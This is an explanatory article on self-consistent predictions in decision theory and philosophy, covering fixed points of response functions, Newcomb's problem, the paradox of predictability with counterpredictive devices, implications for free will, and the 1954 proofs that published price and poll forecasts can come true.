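# Self-consistent prediction loops and deterministic predictors in decision theory

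## What is a self-consistent prediction?

A self-consistent prediction is a forecast of someone's behaviour that still comes true after she hears it and reacts. The idea matters wherever a forecast can reach the people it is about. Economists and sociologists encountered it in price forecasts and election polls, philosophers in arguments about determinism, and decision theorists (who study what it is rational to choose) in puzzles where the payoffs depend on a prediction of the choice. The worry that such forecasts might be impossible dates back to at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued in his thesis that economists cannot in general make accurate forecasts, because publishing a forecast can make it false (cited in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

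Suppose a woman is sitting in front of two buttons. A predictor, meaning anything that forecasts her act before she acts, has to tell her which one she will press. If told nothing, she would press the left button. But any mention of the buttons makes her suspicious of the left one, so she presses the right one whichever button the predictor names. A predictor that had studied only what she does when told nothing would announce "left" and be wrong. The correct announcement is "right", even though she would not have pressed that button if she had been told nothing.

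So the predictor has to allow for the effect of its own forecast, which depends on what it forecasts. As Ismael (2019) puts it in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, it "has to predict what it will predict". If it starts from a guess and corrects it each time to account for her reaction, it may never stop correcting. A better method is to work out what she would do on hearing each forecast it could announce, and look for a forecast that matches what she would then do.

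### Response functions and fixed points

Write P for the announced prediction and A for the act that follows. The response function f is the rule that gives the act for each possible announcement, so A = f(P). An accurate prediction also needs P = A. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, combine the two conditions into one equation:

P = f(P)

A self-consistent prediction is a fixed point of the agent's response function f, meaning that f returns that same prediction when given it as input.

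Economists had the equation decades earlier. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes a 1954 model by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in which suppliers of a commodity adjust their plans to a published price forecast P, and the resulting market price is R(P). A public forecast P* is correct if P* = R(P*). To find P*, the forecaster has to know R, which depends on how far the suppliers believe the forecast. If they only half believe it, the correct forecast is a different number. Similarly, the predictor in the button example must know how much the woman trusts it, as well as what she likes.

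The function can also give a probability. Suppose that when the woman hears "you will press left with probability p", she presses left with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. If she hears 80%, she presses left with probability 32%. If she hears 50%, she presses left with probability 50%, so 50% is the fixed point.

If the prediction is yes/no ("she will press the left button") and no chance is involved, there are only four possible response functions, because each of the two announcements can lead to either of two acts.

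| Response | Act after hearing "yes" | Act after hearing "no" | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | yes | yes | one |
| Always no | no | no | one |
| Conform | yes | no | two |
| Defy | no | yes | none |

It is easy to announce a correct prediction to an agent who acts the same way whatever prediction she hears. A conformer does whatever is predicted, so any announced prediction will be correct, and her dispositions don't determine which one the predictor should make. A defier, called "counterpredictive" in the literature, always does something other than what is predicted, so every announced prediction is false.

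Ismael illustrates the last two rows with a machine that is asked about the answer it is about to display. If the question is whether that answer will be "no", neither reply is true. Displaying "yes" would mean that the answer is "no", and displaying "no" would mean that it isn't. If the question is whether the answer will be "yes", both replies are true, so the machine can display either one.

Palacio-Vera describes similar types in crowds: people who cooperate or defect regardless of what others do, "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. If people believe a forecast, it changes what trackers and hermits do by changing those expectations. He gives bank runs as an example of what trackers produce, and traffic jams as an example of a situation with many hermits, where forecasting a crowded road may be enough to clear it.

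The same counting of fixed points appears in formal work on causal loops, which are chains of causes that lead back to their own starting points. An agent's output travels into her past and returns to her as an input, and the history is consistent only if that input is a fixed point. *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent* (2025) calls the absence of a fixed point the "grandfather antinomy", after the time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather, and the existence of more than one the "bootstrap antinomy". In one of its examples, an agent reverses every bit she receives, but the channel into her past also reverses what she sends, so the two reversals cancel and both histories are consistent. The number of fixed points therefore depends on the whole route from prediction to act. For example, if a messenger swaps "left"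 and "right" in every forecast before a contrarian hears it, the contrarian will do what was originally forecast.

### What it means to have "allowed for" defiance

People often reply to a plan to outwit a predictor by saying that the predictor has already taken the plan into account. This reply can mean at least three things, which support different conclusions.

The prediction may simply be hidden. The predictor seals its forecast in an envelope, and the woman chooses without learning the contents. She can still try to thwart the predictor, for instance by changing her mind at the last second, but the predictor can forecast that too. Since her act does not vary with what is in the envelope, her response function is constant, and exactly one prediction is right. According to Ismael, hidden and revealed predictions differ in that only revealed ones interfere with the events they concern.

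Hiding the prediction in an envelope may not be enough, because the agent might be able to work it out. In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined an agent who has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, derives the prediction, and then acts against it. Rummens and Cuypers point out that her act then depends on the prediction just as if someone had read it to her. A prediction is therefore hidden in the relevant sense only if the agent can neither see it nor derive it.

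The reply may instead mean that the predictor announces a forecast only if it will still be correct after she responds to it. The predictor checks the candidates against f, announces one that is a fixed point, and stays silent if it finds none. Every forecast it announces comes true, but this doesn't show that nobody can defy it, because the people who would have defied every announcement never received one. The woman can also observe and react to silence, so a full description of her has to include what she does when the predictor says nothing.

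The predictor may instead have forecast her response to each possible message: she will press right if she hears "left", and left if she hears "right". It has then predicted f itself, which is part of her policy, the complete rule for what she would do on each possible observation. Every entry in this forecast can be correct, even if she is committed to defying whatever prediction she hears.

Many arguments about prediction confuse this last meaning with the one before it. They start from the claim that the predictor knows exactly how the woman would respond to anything it might say, and conclude that it can tell her what she is going to do. The conclusion follows only if f has a fixed point. If she is a defier, f has no fixed point, so even a predictor that knows f completely has no true prediction to announce.

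### Accurate forecasts that cause nothing

A forecast can be accurate without helping to cause what it predicts. When astronomers predict the position of Jupiter, the gravitational pull of their calculating equipment on the planet is too small to matter. Rummens and Cuypers use this example to show that ordinary successful prediction relies on the forecaster being able to ignore the effects of forecasting.

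In such cases, a shared past links the forecast to the event. Rummens and Cuypers call a universe deterministic when a law-like function maps its state at any one time to a unique state at every later time. A deterministic predictor uses this to work out the act from earlier conditions and exact rules, with no chance involved. If U₀ is the initial state, the prediction P = g(U₀) and the act A = h(U₀) are both functions of it. The two can agree every time because both depend on U₀, just as two clocks agree when the same person has set them.

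Once the agent learns the prediction, it becomes one of the causes of her act, and h(U₀) becomes f(g(U₀)). An embedded predictor is part of the world it predicts and can affect it in this way, while an external predictor is outside that world. Rummens and Cuypers hold that determinism guarantees success only for the external predictor. For the embedded one, g and h already determine P and A, and P = A is a further condition that may or may not hold.

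A prediction can be announced and come true without compelling anyone. Rummens and Cuypers describe a man who learns of a prediction that he will help his neighbour fix a shed. He sees no good reason not to, so he helps. It would be odd to say that he lost his freedom because the prediction fitted his character.

Neither determinism nor predictability implies the other. Robert Nozick makes this point in a communication that takes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*. If an uncaused decision could cause an earlier prediction, choices would be predictable without determinism. Conversely, laws might fix every event but not be recursive, in which case no step-by-step calculation could derive the events from them. So stipulating that a "perfect predictor" is never wrong about what actually happens leaves open how it predicts.

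### Newcomb's problem

The standard puzzle about choosing under a hidden prediction comes from the physicist William Newcomb and first appeared in print in Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the usual version, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. She knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and that it put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both.

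| | Prediction: opaque box only | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act whose performance would be evidence of the best outcome. It weights each payoff by the probability of the prediction given the act. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work this out for a predictor that is right 90% of the time:

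- Opaque box only: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Her choice comes after the prediction and has no effect on it, so the probability that the million is already in the box is some number q, and q is the same whichever act she considers:

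- Opaque box only: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of q, and CDT recommends it.

The two theories agree on the facts of the case but differ over whether a correlation between act and prediction should affect the choice when the act does not cause the prediction. Nozick argues for discounting the correlation with the example of a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also inclines its bearers towards scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career, but choosing one would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick says it would be "perfectly wild" for him to become a baseball player for that reason, because nothing he does now can change who his father was. Defenders of one-boxing answer that people who reason their way to taking both boxes predictably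 leave with $1,000. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the puzzle, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both.

The exact figure of 90% matters little, because with these payoffs EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, treat the high success rate as a way of dramatising the case, and the causal independence of the box's contents from the choice as the essential part. Some philosophers think one-boxing is plainly rational if the predictor is certain to be right, since the agent will then get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causalist's reply that an agent who takes one box is certain to get $1,000,000, but would still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

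The phrase "right 90% of the time" is ambiguous. The calculation above assumes that 90% of the people who take one box were predicted to do so. The phrase could also mean that 90% of the predictor's one-box forecasts come true, and Schmidtz and Wright note that neither figure implies the other. Suppose the predictor forecasts one box for 100 people and both boxes for 900, and 90% of each group do as predicted. Then 180 people take one box, 90 from each group, but only the 90 who were predicted to take one box find the million.

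Newcomb's problem also allows for an agent who wants to defy the predictor. Some readers who wrote in planned to settle on one box while the predictor was studying them, then hoped to switch to both at the last minute. Nozick replied that they "gave the predictor too little credit", since a predictor good enough for the story would foresee the switch. He had also ruled out coin-tossing by stipulating that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that the agent will let a random event decide. Both answers work because the prediction is hidden. If the opaque box were glass, the agent would see the prediction before she chose, and her response function would no longer have to be constant.

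## Can a predictor be right about an agent who does the opposite of what it announces?

A predictor can be right about a counterpredictive agent only if it keeps its prediction from her. Philosophers call this limit the paradox of predictability, because it seems to conflict with determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every item in it, and could analyse the data. Such an intelligence should be able to predict whether a light bulb will be on. But if it has to answer by switching a second bulb on for yes or off for no, a simple circuit that keeps the two bulbs in opposite states will make its answer wrong.

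### The red and green light device

Ismael describes a box with a red light, a green light and an input for predictions. The box flashes red if the input is "green" and green if the input is "red". Takács (2024), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, adapts the philosopher Richard Holton's version, which adds a timetable. A superintelligent predictor knows every physical law, has all the computing power it needs, and knows that the box's only purpose is to make it fail. At 11:59 it must press a blue or a red button to predict which bulb will light at noon. A sensor detects its choice, and at noon the bulb of the other color lights.

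The box is a deterministic circuit with two possible inputs and two possible outputs, so a bystander who sees the predictor's forecast can confidently say what will happen next. Only a predictor whose own forecast goes into the box has trouble, because the box does the opposite of that forecast.

Even a bystander can count on being right only while the box does not respond to her forecast too. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, notes that an agent with n options can falsify at most n − 1 conflicting predictions at once. For example, if one predictor announces "red" and another "green", a box with only those two lights has to make one of them right.

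### Three constraints on two quantities

Rummens and Cuypers derive the predictor's failure in a way that shows what determinism does and does not guarantee. They set aside all practical limits, so the predictor can measure the universe exactly and calculate as much as it likes. At time t₀ the universe is in state U₀. At t₁ the predictor writes down its prediction P, and at t₂ the device performs its act A. Let 0 stand for green and 1 for red. If the predictor is to succeed, three equations must hold:

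1. P = g(U₀). The laws and the initial state fix what the predictor writes.
2. A = h(U₀). The laws and the initial state fix what the device does.
3. P = A. What the predictor writes is correct.

The first two equations already determine the only two unknowns, P and A. The third requires P and A to be equal, which may not hold, just as x = 2 and y = 3 cannot also satisfy x = y. P and A do match in many cases, but determinism alone does not ensure it.

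With the light device they cannot match. The device receives the prediction, so A depends on P, and it always does the opposite, so A = not-P. Putting this into the third equation gives

P = not-P

which has no solution. Learning more about the wiring would not help the predictor, because the equation would stay the same.

Even when the equation has no solution, something definite happens at t₁. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor writes 0, meaning "green", whenever it fails to find a unique answer. The device then flashes red. Everyone can work this out beforehand, including the predictor, but if the predictor therefore wrote "red", the device would flash green. So the predictor can privately predict the color correctly, but no prediction it announces can be correct.

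A predictor outside the universe does not have this difficulty. If its prediction is P*, the equations are P = g(U₀), A = h(U₀) and P* = A. These are three equations in three unknowns, so there is always a solution.

| Embedded predictor announces | Device flashes | External predictor's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Green (the default) | Red | Red |
| Red | Green | Green |

No device can be built to defy the external predictor. It would have to make A = not-P*, but P* is by definition whatever A turns out to be, so the device would have to make A = not-A, which is impossible. The external prediction is not an event in the device's world, so the device cannot detect and reverse it.

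The external predictor would lose this advantage if it sent a message. Syrakos (2023), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, shows this with a row of dominoes and a heavy block that can sit in either of two slots near the last domino. In one slot the block props the domino up, and in the other it lets the domino fall. Someone who leaves the row alone can easily predict the result from the block's position. But if she has to signal her forecast by moving the block, she can't give a correct one, because she must put the block where it props the domino up to predict "it will fall" and where it lets the domino fall to predict "it will stand". This is true even though she is outside the row and knows all the laws and the whole initial state. A predictor's location matters only because it bears on whether the forecast affects the outcome.

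Of the four possible deterministic response functions for a yes/no prediction, only the defier's has no fixed point. The paradox therefore does not support Rummens and Cuypers's broader expectation that equations of the form P = f(P) will generally have no solution.

### Can the predictor win by thinking one step further?

People often imagine the predictor and the agent trying to outthink each other. The predictor works out that she will choose left, realises that she will foresee this forecast and switch to right, and changes its forecast to "right". She foresees that too and switches back to left. Whichever side thinks one step further seems bound to win.

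In Scriven's original argument, the agent works out the prediction herself rather than hearing it announced. He calls her contrapredictive if she values being unpredictable more than the difference between her best and worst options. Suppose one dish is worth 10 to her, another is worth 4, and she gains a bonus of 7 if she orders a dish that wasn't predicted. If the predictor expects her to order the better dish, she gets 10 for ordering it and 4 + 7 = 11 for ordering the worse one, so she orders the worse one.

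She also knows what data the predictor has, and she can calculate everything that follows from the data before she has to choose. If the data imply that she will choose a particular option, she will work this out and choose something else. Scriven concludes that the data must imply either a false prediction or none. He adds that working out the prediction and choosing something else is a better strategy for her than choosing at random. With two options, a coin toss matches the prediction half the time and so loses half the bonus on average, while reversing the prediction never loses any.

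David Lewis and Jane Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that Scriven's argument assumes the agent can do enough calculation, whatever her limits of speed, memory and time. They object that she and the predictor cannot both do enough, because each has to work through the other's reasoning, including the other's reconstruction of their own. Suppose each needs one minute more than the other takes. If she takes ten minutes, the predictor needs eleven, and then she needs twelve, so no pair of times is long enough for both. It may therefore be impossible to meet all of Scriven's conditions at once, in which case his argument does not show that anyone is unpredictable in principle.

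Rummens and Cuypers reply that the race is a distraction. They distinguish three ways of understanding it, which give different answers about a predictor that has reasoned one step further.

If both sides calculate at finite speeds, a predictor that makes the last correction before time runs out will be right, because the agent is still reacting to an older forecast. But for any given predictor there could be a faster agent, and a single failure is enough to show that the predictor cannot forecast everything.

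If the predictor and the agent both calculate infinitely fast, every correction is followed by another, so it means nothing to say that one of them calculates "one step further". The forecast alternates between left and right without settling, which is the equation P = not-P written out as a sequence. The predictor has to fall back on a default forecast, and the agent does the opposite.

If the predictor is infinitely fast and the agent is not, the predictor can always be right by waiting to announce its prediction until the agent no longer has time to react. With a very quick agent, it has to wait until almost the moment of action. A camera that photographs the agent's hand on its way to the button could do about as well by then, and Rummens and Cuypers doubt that such a late announcement still deserves to be called a prediction.

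They rule out all three possibilities by requiring the predictor to commit to an answer at a fixed time, early enough for the agent to respond. In Takács's version, the predictor can think for a thousand years before 11:59, but the box still has a minute to reverse the result. Ismael makes the same point about causal order. The mechanism operates on the predictor's final answer, so it acts after the predictor however much information and computing power the predictor has.

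Thinking one step further therefore helps the predictor only if the last step stays hidden from the agent. Scriven allows such an exception. He says a predictor can succeed against a contrapredictive agent if she wrongly believes she has all its data, the data she has indicate a definite choice, and the predictor's actual data let it foresee how she will react. For example, she may think it expects her to go left, and so go right, while the predictor knows she thinks this because it has information she lacks.

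### Why do a perfect predictor and a working defier never meet?

As shown above, an embedded predictor cannot correctly announce what a working counterpredictive device will do. Many philosophers also want to know what prevents the predictor from succeeding, since the device is easy to build and determinism seems to allow for a predictor that knows everything relevant. To calculate the future, the predictor needs to know the state of the universe, know the laws, and work out what follows. Explanations differ on which of these it cannot do.

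#### The state of the universe

Ismael argues that no embedded predictor can have the information that Laplace's intelligence would need. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events, however long, is enough to fix a future event. Suppose a predictor has recorded everything it can find up to a second before noon. The laws still allow a universe that contains all those events and also a meteorite about to hit the box. To rule this out, the predictor would have to know that its list is complete, which no amount of observation can establish.

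Relativity makes the gap easier to see, because nothing can travel faster than light. An event at 11:59 within about 18 million kilometres of the box could affect it by noon, but a predictor beside the box at 11:59 could not yet have received a signal from most such events. So the predictor always has to answer without information about some of the influences that help determine the result.

Dorst objects in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor doesn't need to know the total state, because it could guess it. Suppose it collects a great deal of information, stops, assumes that there is nothing else, and happens to be right. It then calculates correctly from true information, so its forecast should be true, but the device will falsify it. Ismael's argument explains why the predictor cannot be certain about the state, but not why a lucky guess would also fail.

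Dorst gives the example of a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules fix each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant might explore all of it and work out its complete state at some past moment. Dorst also says that Ismael's standard for knowledge seems too strict. Under that standard, nobody could know that there are no gold cubes heavier than 100,000 tonnes, since this too depends on there being nothing else out there.

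The guessing objection succeeds against the claim that the predictor fails because it lacks information. Distant events also seem irrelevant to an ordinary light box, whose behaviour an electrician can predict if somebody else supplies the input. But Ismael also argues that every route from the past to the device's output passes through the prediction, so the prediction interferes with the output it is meant to predict. This part of Ismael's account does not depend on ignorance, so Dorst's objection does not affect it. It is close to what Rummens and Cuypers had already said.

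#### The laws

Dorst's own explanation is that the predictor must be wrong about the laws of nature. It relies on Humeanism, the view that laws are patterns in everything that ever happens. Dorst compares a Humean law to a melody, which depends on all its notes but does not produce them. On the rival view, laws exist at each moment and govern what comes next. Ismael had proposed the Humean solution in her 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free* and later gave it up.

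If laws summarise the whole of history, they also summarise the predictor's announcement and the device's response. Suppose the predictor calculates from some set of laws that the light will be red, and announces this. The device then turns the light green, so those laws were not a correct summary. Starting from different laws would not help, because the device would still respond to the announcement by doing the opposite.

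Dorst thinks the rival view has no comparable explanation. Imagine you find a stone tablet on which God has written everything that will ever happen. You look up what the device will do, read "red", and announce it, but the device flashes green. You must have misread the tablet, however often you checked it. Similarly, suppose a scientist, Avi, has guessed the laws and the state of the universe at some past time. Her colleague Trey then announces that he will derive a prediction from her guess and give it to a counterpredictive device. Avi should now be much less confident in her guess, even though it concerns matters settled long before Trey had his idea, and revising it would not help her.

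Dorst concedes that the Humean explanation works only if there are not yet any facts about the future when the predictor makes its forecast. Otherwise the laws would already be settled, and the predictor could guess them. The explanation therefore requires a theory of time on which only the present exists, or only the past and present. Dorst also concedes that the view that only the present exists seems to conflict with some of our best physics, and that philosophers have hardly explored how either view would combine with Humeanism.

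A more serious objection is that the predictor need not be wrong about the laws. In Rummens and Cuypers's default case, it knows the laws, the state and that the device will flash red, but it announces "green" because it has to announce something, so its beliefs are true even though its announcement is false. Dorst's argument covers only a predictor that announces exactly what it has calculated from the laws, and it is doubtful that such a predictor could finish the calculation.

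In a deterministic universe, Avi's guess, Trey's plan and the wiring of his device all result from the earlier state that Avi is guessing about. If she had guessed differently, that state or the laws would have been different too. There is no possible history in which she guesses correctly, Trey calculates correctly and announces the result, and the device works. Dorst could reply that this restates the impossibility without explaining it, but it does remove the suggestion of backward causation.

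#### The calculation

Syrakos describes a computer that sits in a sealed room with the dominoes and simulates everything in the room, including itself. It has to predict whether the last domino will fall and then signal the answer by moving the block with a mechanical arm. The calculation would break down when the simulation reaches the moment the arm moves, because the arm's direction depends on the prediction the computer has not finished making. The computer could assume an answer and correct it afterwards, but the corrections would alternate for ever between "fall" and "stand".

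Victor Gijsbers relates the failure to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will halt or run for ever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, looping for ever if the prediction is that it will halt and halting if the prediction is that it will loop. The first program would therefore be wrong about the second.

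Gijsbers holds that the paradox of predictability has the same structure, according to Takács, who defends this view. The paradox can arise even if no one reveals the prediction and the predictor isn't part of the universe, as long as the procedure that produces the prediction can run inside the universe. An agent in the universe could then run the procedure on herself and do the opposite of its output. Any predictor that relied on the same procedure would be wrong about her, even if it had no physical body.

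This account fits Scriven's agent, who defeats the predictor by copying its calculation, but it fits the light box poorly. The box copies nothing and calculates almost nothing. It lights the bulb opposite to the button the predictor presses, so every question about it has a computable answer. Turing's theorem also concerns programs that may run forever, whereas the box always acts at noon. Takács reports that Stefan Rummens has rejected Gijsbers's construction as artificial mathematics with no bearing on human agents. Ismael makes a similar complaint about Seth Lloyd, a physicist who uses the halting problem to explain why people cannot foresee their own decisions. Even if the halting problem were solved and a person had a quick, reliable simulation of their own decision, they could look at the result and then decide otherwise.

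Takács concludes more broadly that no physical agent can ever predict her own decision. Her argument, based on the work of the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, is that learning a prediction changes the agent's brain, which makes the calculation behind the prediction out of date. But a change in the brain need not change the decision. Someone who learns that she will order soup may still order it. The argument shows that a prediction has to allow for its own effect, but not that this is impossible.

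Dorst rejects computational explanations, arguing that a predictor unable to do the calculation could still guess its result. But that result is the colour of the light, and Dorst says elsewhere that it is "perfectly obvious" why nobody can correctly guess the colour if the guess goes into the device. So the appeal to guessing brings back only the part of the puzzle that Dorst already finds obvious.

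#### Nothing to explain

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that the paradox can be resolved without denying that a perfect embedded predictor is possible. They compare the predictor to a speaker who tells someone that she will eat eggs at breakfast tomorrow, insists that this forecast is correct, and adds that hearing it will make her decide against eggs. What the speaker says is incoherent, and we can see this without a theory of laws, space-time or computation. The problem doesn't depend on determinism either, since it also arises for a being that receives information from the future and passes it on to the device.

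Dorst agrees that the combination is logically impossible but thinks that an explanation is still worth having. Mathematicians who have proved a theorem often look for another proof that shows why it is true. Similarly, someone who asks why an unstoppable force and an immovable object cannot both exist will learn that there is no largest possible force and that whether an object moves depends on the forces acting on it, which will correct her idea of what a force is.

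The comparison is fair, but the correction needed here may be small. An announced prediction can affect what it describes, though people tend to think of predictions as descriptions that leave their subject unchanged. Syrakos shows this by restating the domino task without the word "prediction": put the block where it props the domino up and have the domino fall, or put it where the domino will fall and have the domino stand. Nobody would expect more knowledge of physics to help with this task.

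On this view, the predictor and the device can exist in the same universe and even interact. The predictor can foresee everything the device will do, including its response to whatever the predictor eventually says. If someone makes the predictor announce a colour to the device, the announcement will be false, and the predictor can foresee that too. But no predictor can make only true announcements regardless of what it has to announce and to whom. Laplace claimed only that his intelligence would know what was going to happen, not that it could always announce it truthfully.

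### What follows for free will

The paradox does not refute determinism, though it may seem to. Syrakos imagines scanning every molecule in his body and running a simulation, which shows that in two minutes he will get up and go to the fridge. He reads the result and stays in his chair for an hour, hungry. He has not broken the laws of physics, because the simulation described what his body would do if he did not see the result. A light box, which nobody thinks is free, does the same thing whenever it flashes the wrong colour.

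Being able to falsify announced predictions is not sufficient for free will. Scriven thought human behaviour was essentially unpredictable, but Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused the claim that a predictor cannot correctly deduce an agent's act with the claim that the facts do not imply it. The predictor fails because the agent will make the same deduction and then do something else. In a deterministic universe, the facts still imply what she will do, and an external predictor could infer it.

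Rummens and Cuypers think that the paradox may still help compatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism can both be real. Most people accept some predictions about themselves and reject others, depending on what else they learn. For example, someone may decide to prove a prediction wrong because she learns that the predictor is trying to manipulate her, or that the prediction rests on a biological urge she does not endorse. Rummens and Cuypers call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" and point out that a fully deterministic mechanism could provide it. They also conjecture that such control is an essential part of free agency.

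An incompatibilist can accept that people have this control but deny that it is enough for free will. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature settle which predictions a person will reject, and an external predictor could list them in advance. Syrakos argues this and concludes that the paradox has no bearing on free will. Takács is more hopeful. She suggests that a free act must be impossible to calculate beforehand, so refuting complete predictability removes an obstacle to freedom. But the paradox does not show that ordinary human acts are unpredictable in this way, because a predictor that does not announce its predictions may still be right about all of them.

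The paradox does undermine one fatalistic picture of determinism, in which the laws fix what someone will do, a good enough predictor could tell her what it is, and she would then do it however hard she tried not to. Ismael thinks determinism seems threatening largely because it appears to make the ability to defy such a prediction an illusion. The light box shows that this ability is real and compatible with determinism. Someone disposed to do the opposite of any prediction she hears will do so, and the past and the laws bring this about through her decision.

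## When is there a prediction that comes true after it is announced?

A light box that shows red when green is announced, and green when red is announced, falsifies every announcement because it has no output between the two. Forecasters more often publish a number, such as a price or a share of the vote, and people who react to it may shift the result only slightly. Two papers from 1954 proved that some announced forecast will come true if the result stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the result only slightly.

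Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a published price forecast can come true even though people react to it. Herbert Simon proved the same for published election polls. Morgenstern had doubted that such forecasts were possible, because people would also react to each corrected forecast. According to Palacio-Vera, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is private prediction, which means working out what will happen if nobody publishes a forecast.

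### Why a continuous response is enough

Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will win a share p of the vote, and voters react so that she actually wins f(p). Both shares are between 0 and 1, inclusive. Let d(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast.

- If the pollster announces 0, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, so d(0) ≥ 0.
- If the pollster announces 1, the result cannot be higher than the forecast, so d(1) ≤ 0.
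- Since f is continuous, d is continuous too. The intermediate value theorem states that a continuous function cannot get from one side of zero to the other without passing through zero. So d(p) = 0 for some p, and for that p, f(p) = p.

The curve of f runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge and has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

The proof also depends on the limits. If a price had no ceiling and every forecast pushed it to one dollar above the forecast, the response would be continuous, but no forecast would be right.

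In the first of three example polls, some voters like to back a winner. If the pollster announces that a candidate will win a share p of the vote, she wins f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Suppose she would win 55% without a poll. If the pollster publishes that figure, she wins 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 57.5%. The correct announcement satisfies p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so 0.5p = 0.3 and p = 0.6. If the pollster announces 60%, she wins 60%.

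Now suppose some voters prefer to help whoever is behind, so that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. After an announcement of 55%, she gets 52.5%. A higher forecast always lowers her vote, but a forecast of about 53.3% still comes true, because it solves p = 0.8 − 0.5p.

Finally, suppose voters care only about whether the poll puts her below 50%. If it does, her supporters rally and she wins 60%. If it doesn't, many of them stay at home and she wins 40%. Any forecast below 50% is too low and any other forecast is too high, because f jumps from above the diagonal to below it at p = 0.5. The pollster's smallest possible error is 10 points, which comes from announcing 50%.

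A poll may have to forecast several numbers at once, such as the shares of five parties, each of which depends on the whole forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers this case, but the intermediate value theorem does not. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself has at least one fixed point. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The possible ways of dividing the vote among the parties form such a region. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's theorem, although Simon did not need it. According to MacTutor's biography *Karl Egil Aubert*, Aubert, a Norwegian mathematician, complained that the intermediate value theorem would have been enough for Simon.

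### Finding the forecast

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but does not give a way to find it. One obvious method is to start from a guess, work out the result it would produce, use that as the next guess, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. This can fail even when a correct forecast exists, because the corrections can move the guesses away from it. The philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 theorem to depend on this method, so that correct public forecasts would be possible if the corrections settled down. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake in their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965).

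Suppose the jump in the last poll is replaced with a steep slope. The candidate wins 60% after any forecast up to 45%, and 40% after any forecast of 55% or more. Between 45% and 55%, her result falls by two points for every point added to the forecast. The response is now continuous, and announcing 50% gives her 50%. But a pollster who starts at 51% and keeps revising the forecast to match the latest result never reaches 50%.

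| Response | Successive forecasts, starting from 51% | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Voters back the winner | 51, 55.5, 57.8, 58.9, 59.4 … | 60% |
| Voters help the underdog | 51, 54.5, 52.8, 53.6, 53.2 … | 53.3% |
| Steep reaction near 50% | 51, 48, 54, 42, 60, 40, 60, 40 … | 50% |

Each correction multiplies the distance from the correct forecast by the slope of f. In the first two rows the slope is 0.5 or −0.5, so the distance halves each time. In the last row the slope near 50% is −2, so the distance doubles until the forecast leaves the steep part of f. The forecast then alternates between 60% and 40% forever.

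A pollster who knows f can avoid this by repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts. The pollster first works out privately what result a forecast of 50% would produce. If the result would be higher than the forecast, the pollster searches between 50% and 100%, and if it would be lower, between 0% and 50%. The pollster then tests the middle of the remaining range in the same way. Ten such steps narrow the range to about a tenth of a percentage point, however steep the response is, as long as it is continuous.

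Knowing f is hard, as it was in Grunberg and Modigliani's price model. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of that model, in which farmers decide how much to grow before they know the price. If the published forecast is exactly right, the market price oscillates less and less and settles at its equilibrium, but if the forecast is even slightly wrong, the price never reaches that equilibrium, whether or not the farmers fully believe the forecast.

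Palacio-Vera's own model requires less of the forecaster, because people in it revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough people are contrarian hermits, the crowd tends to return to the same stable level after a disturbance. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If everyone is a crowd-following tracker who believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not.

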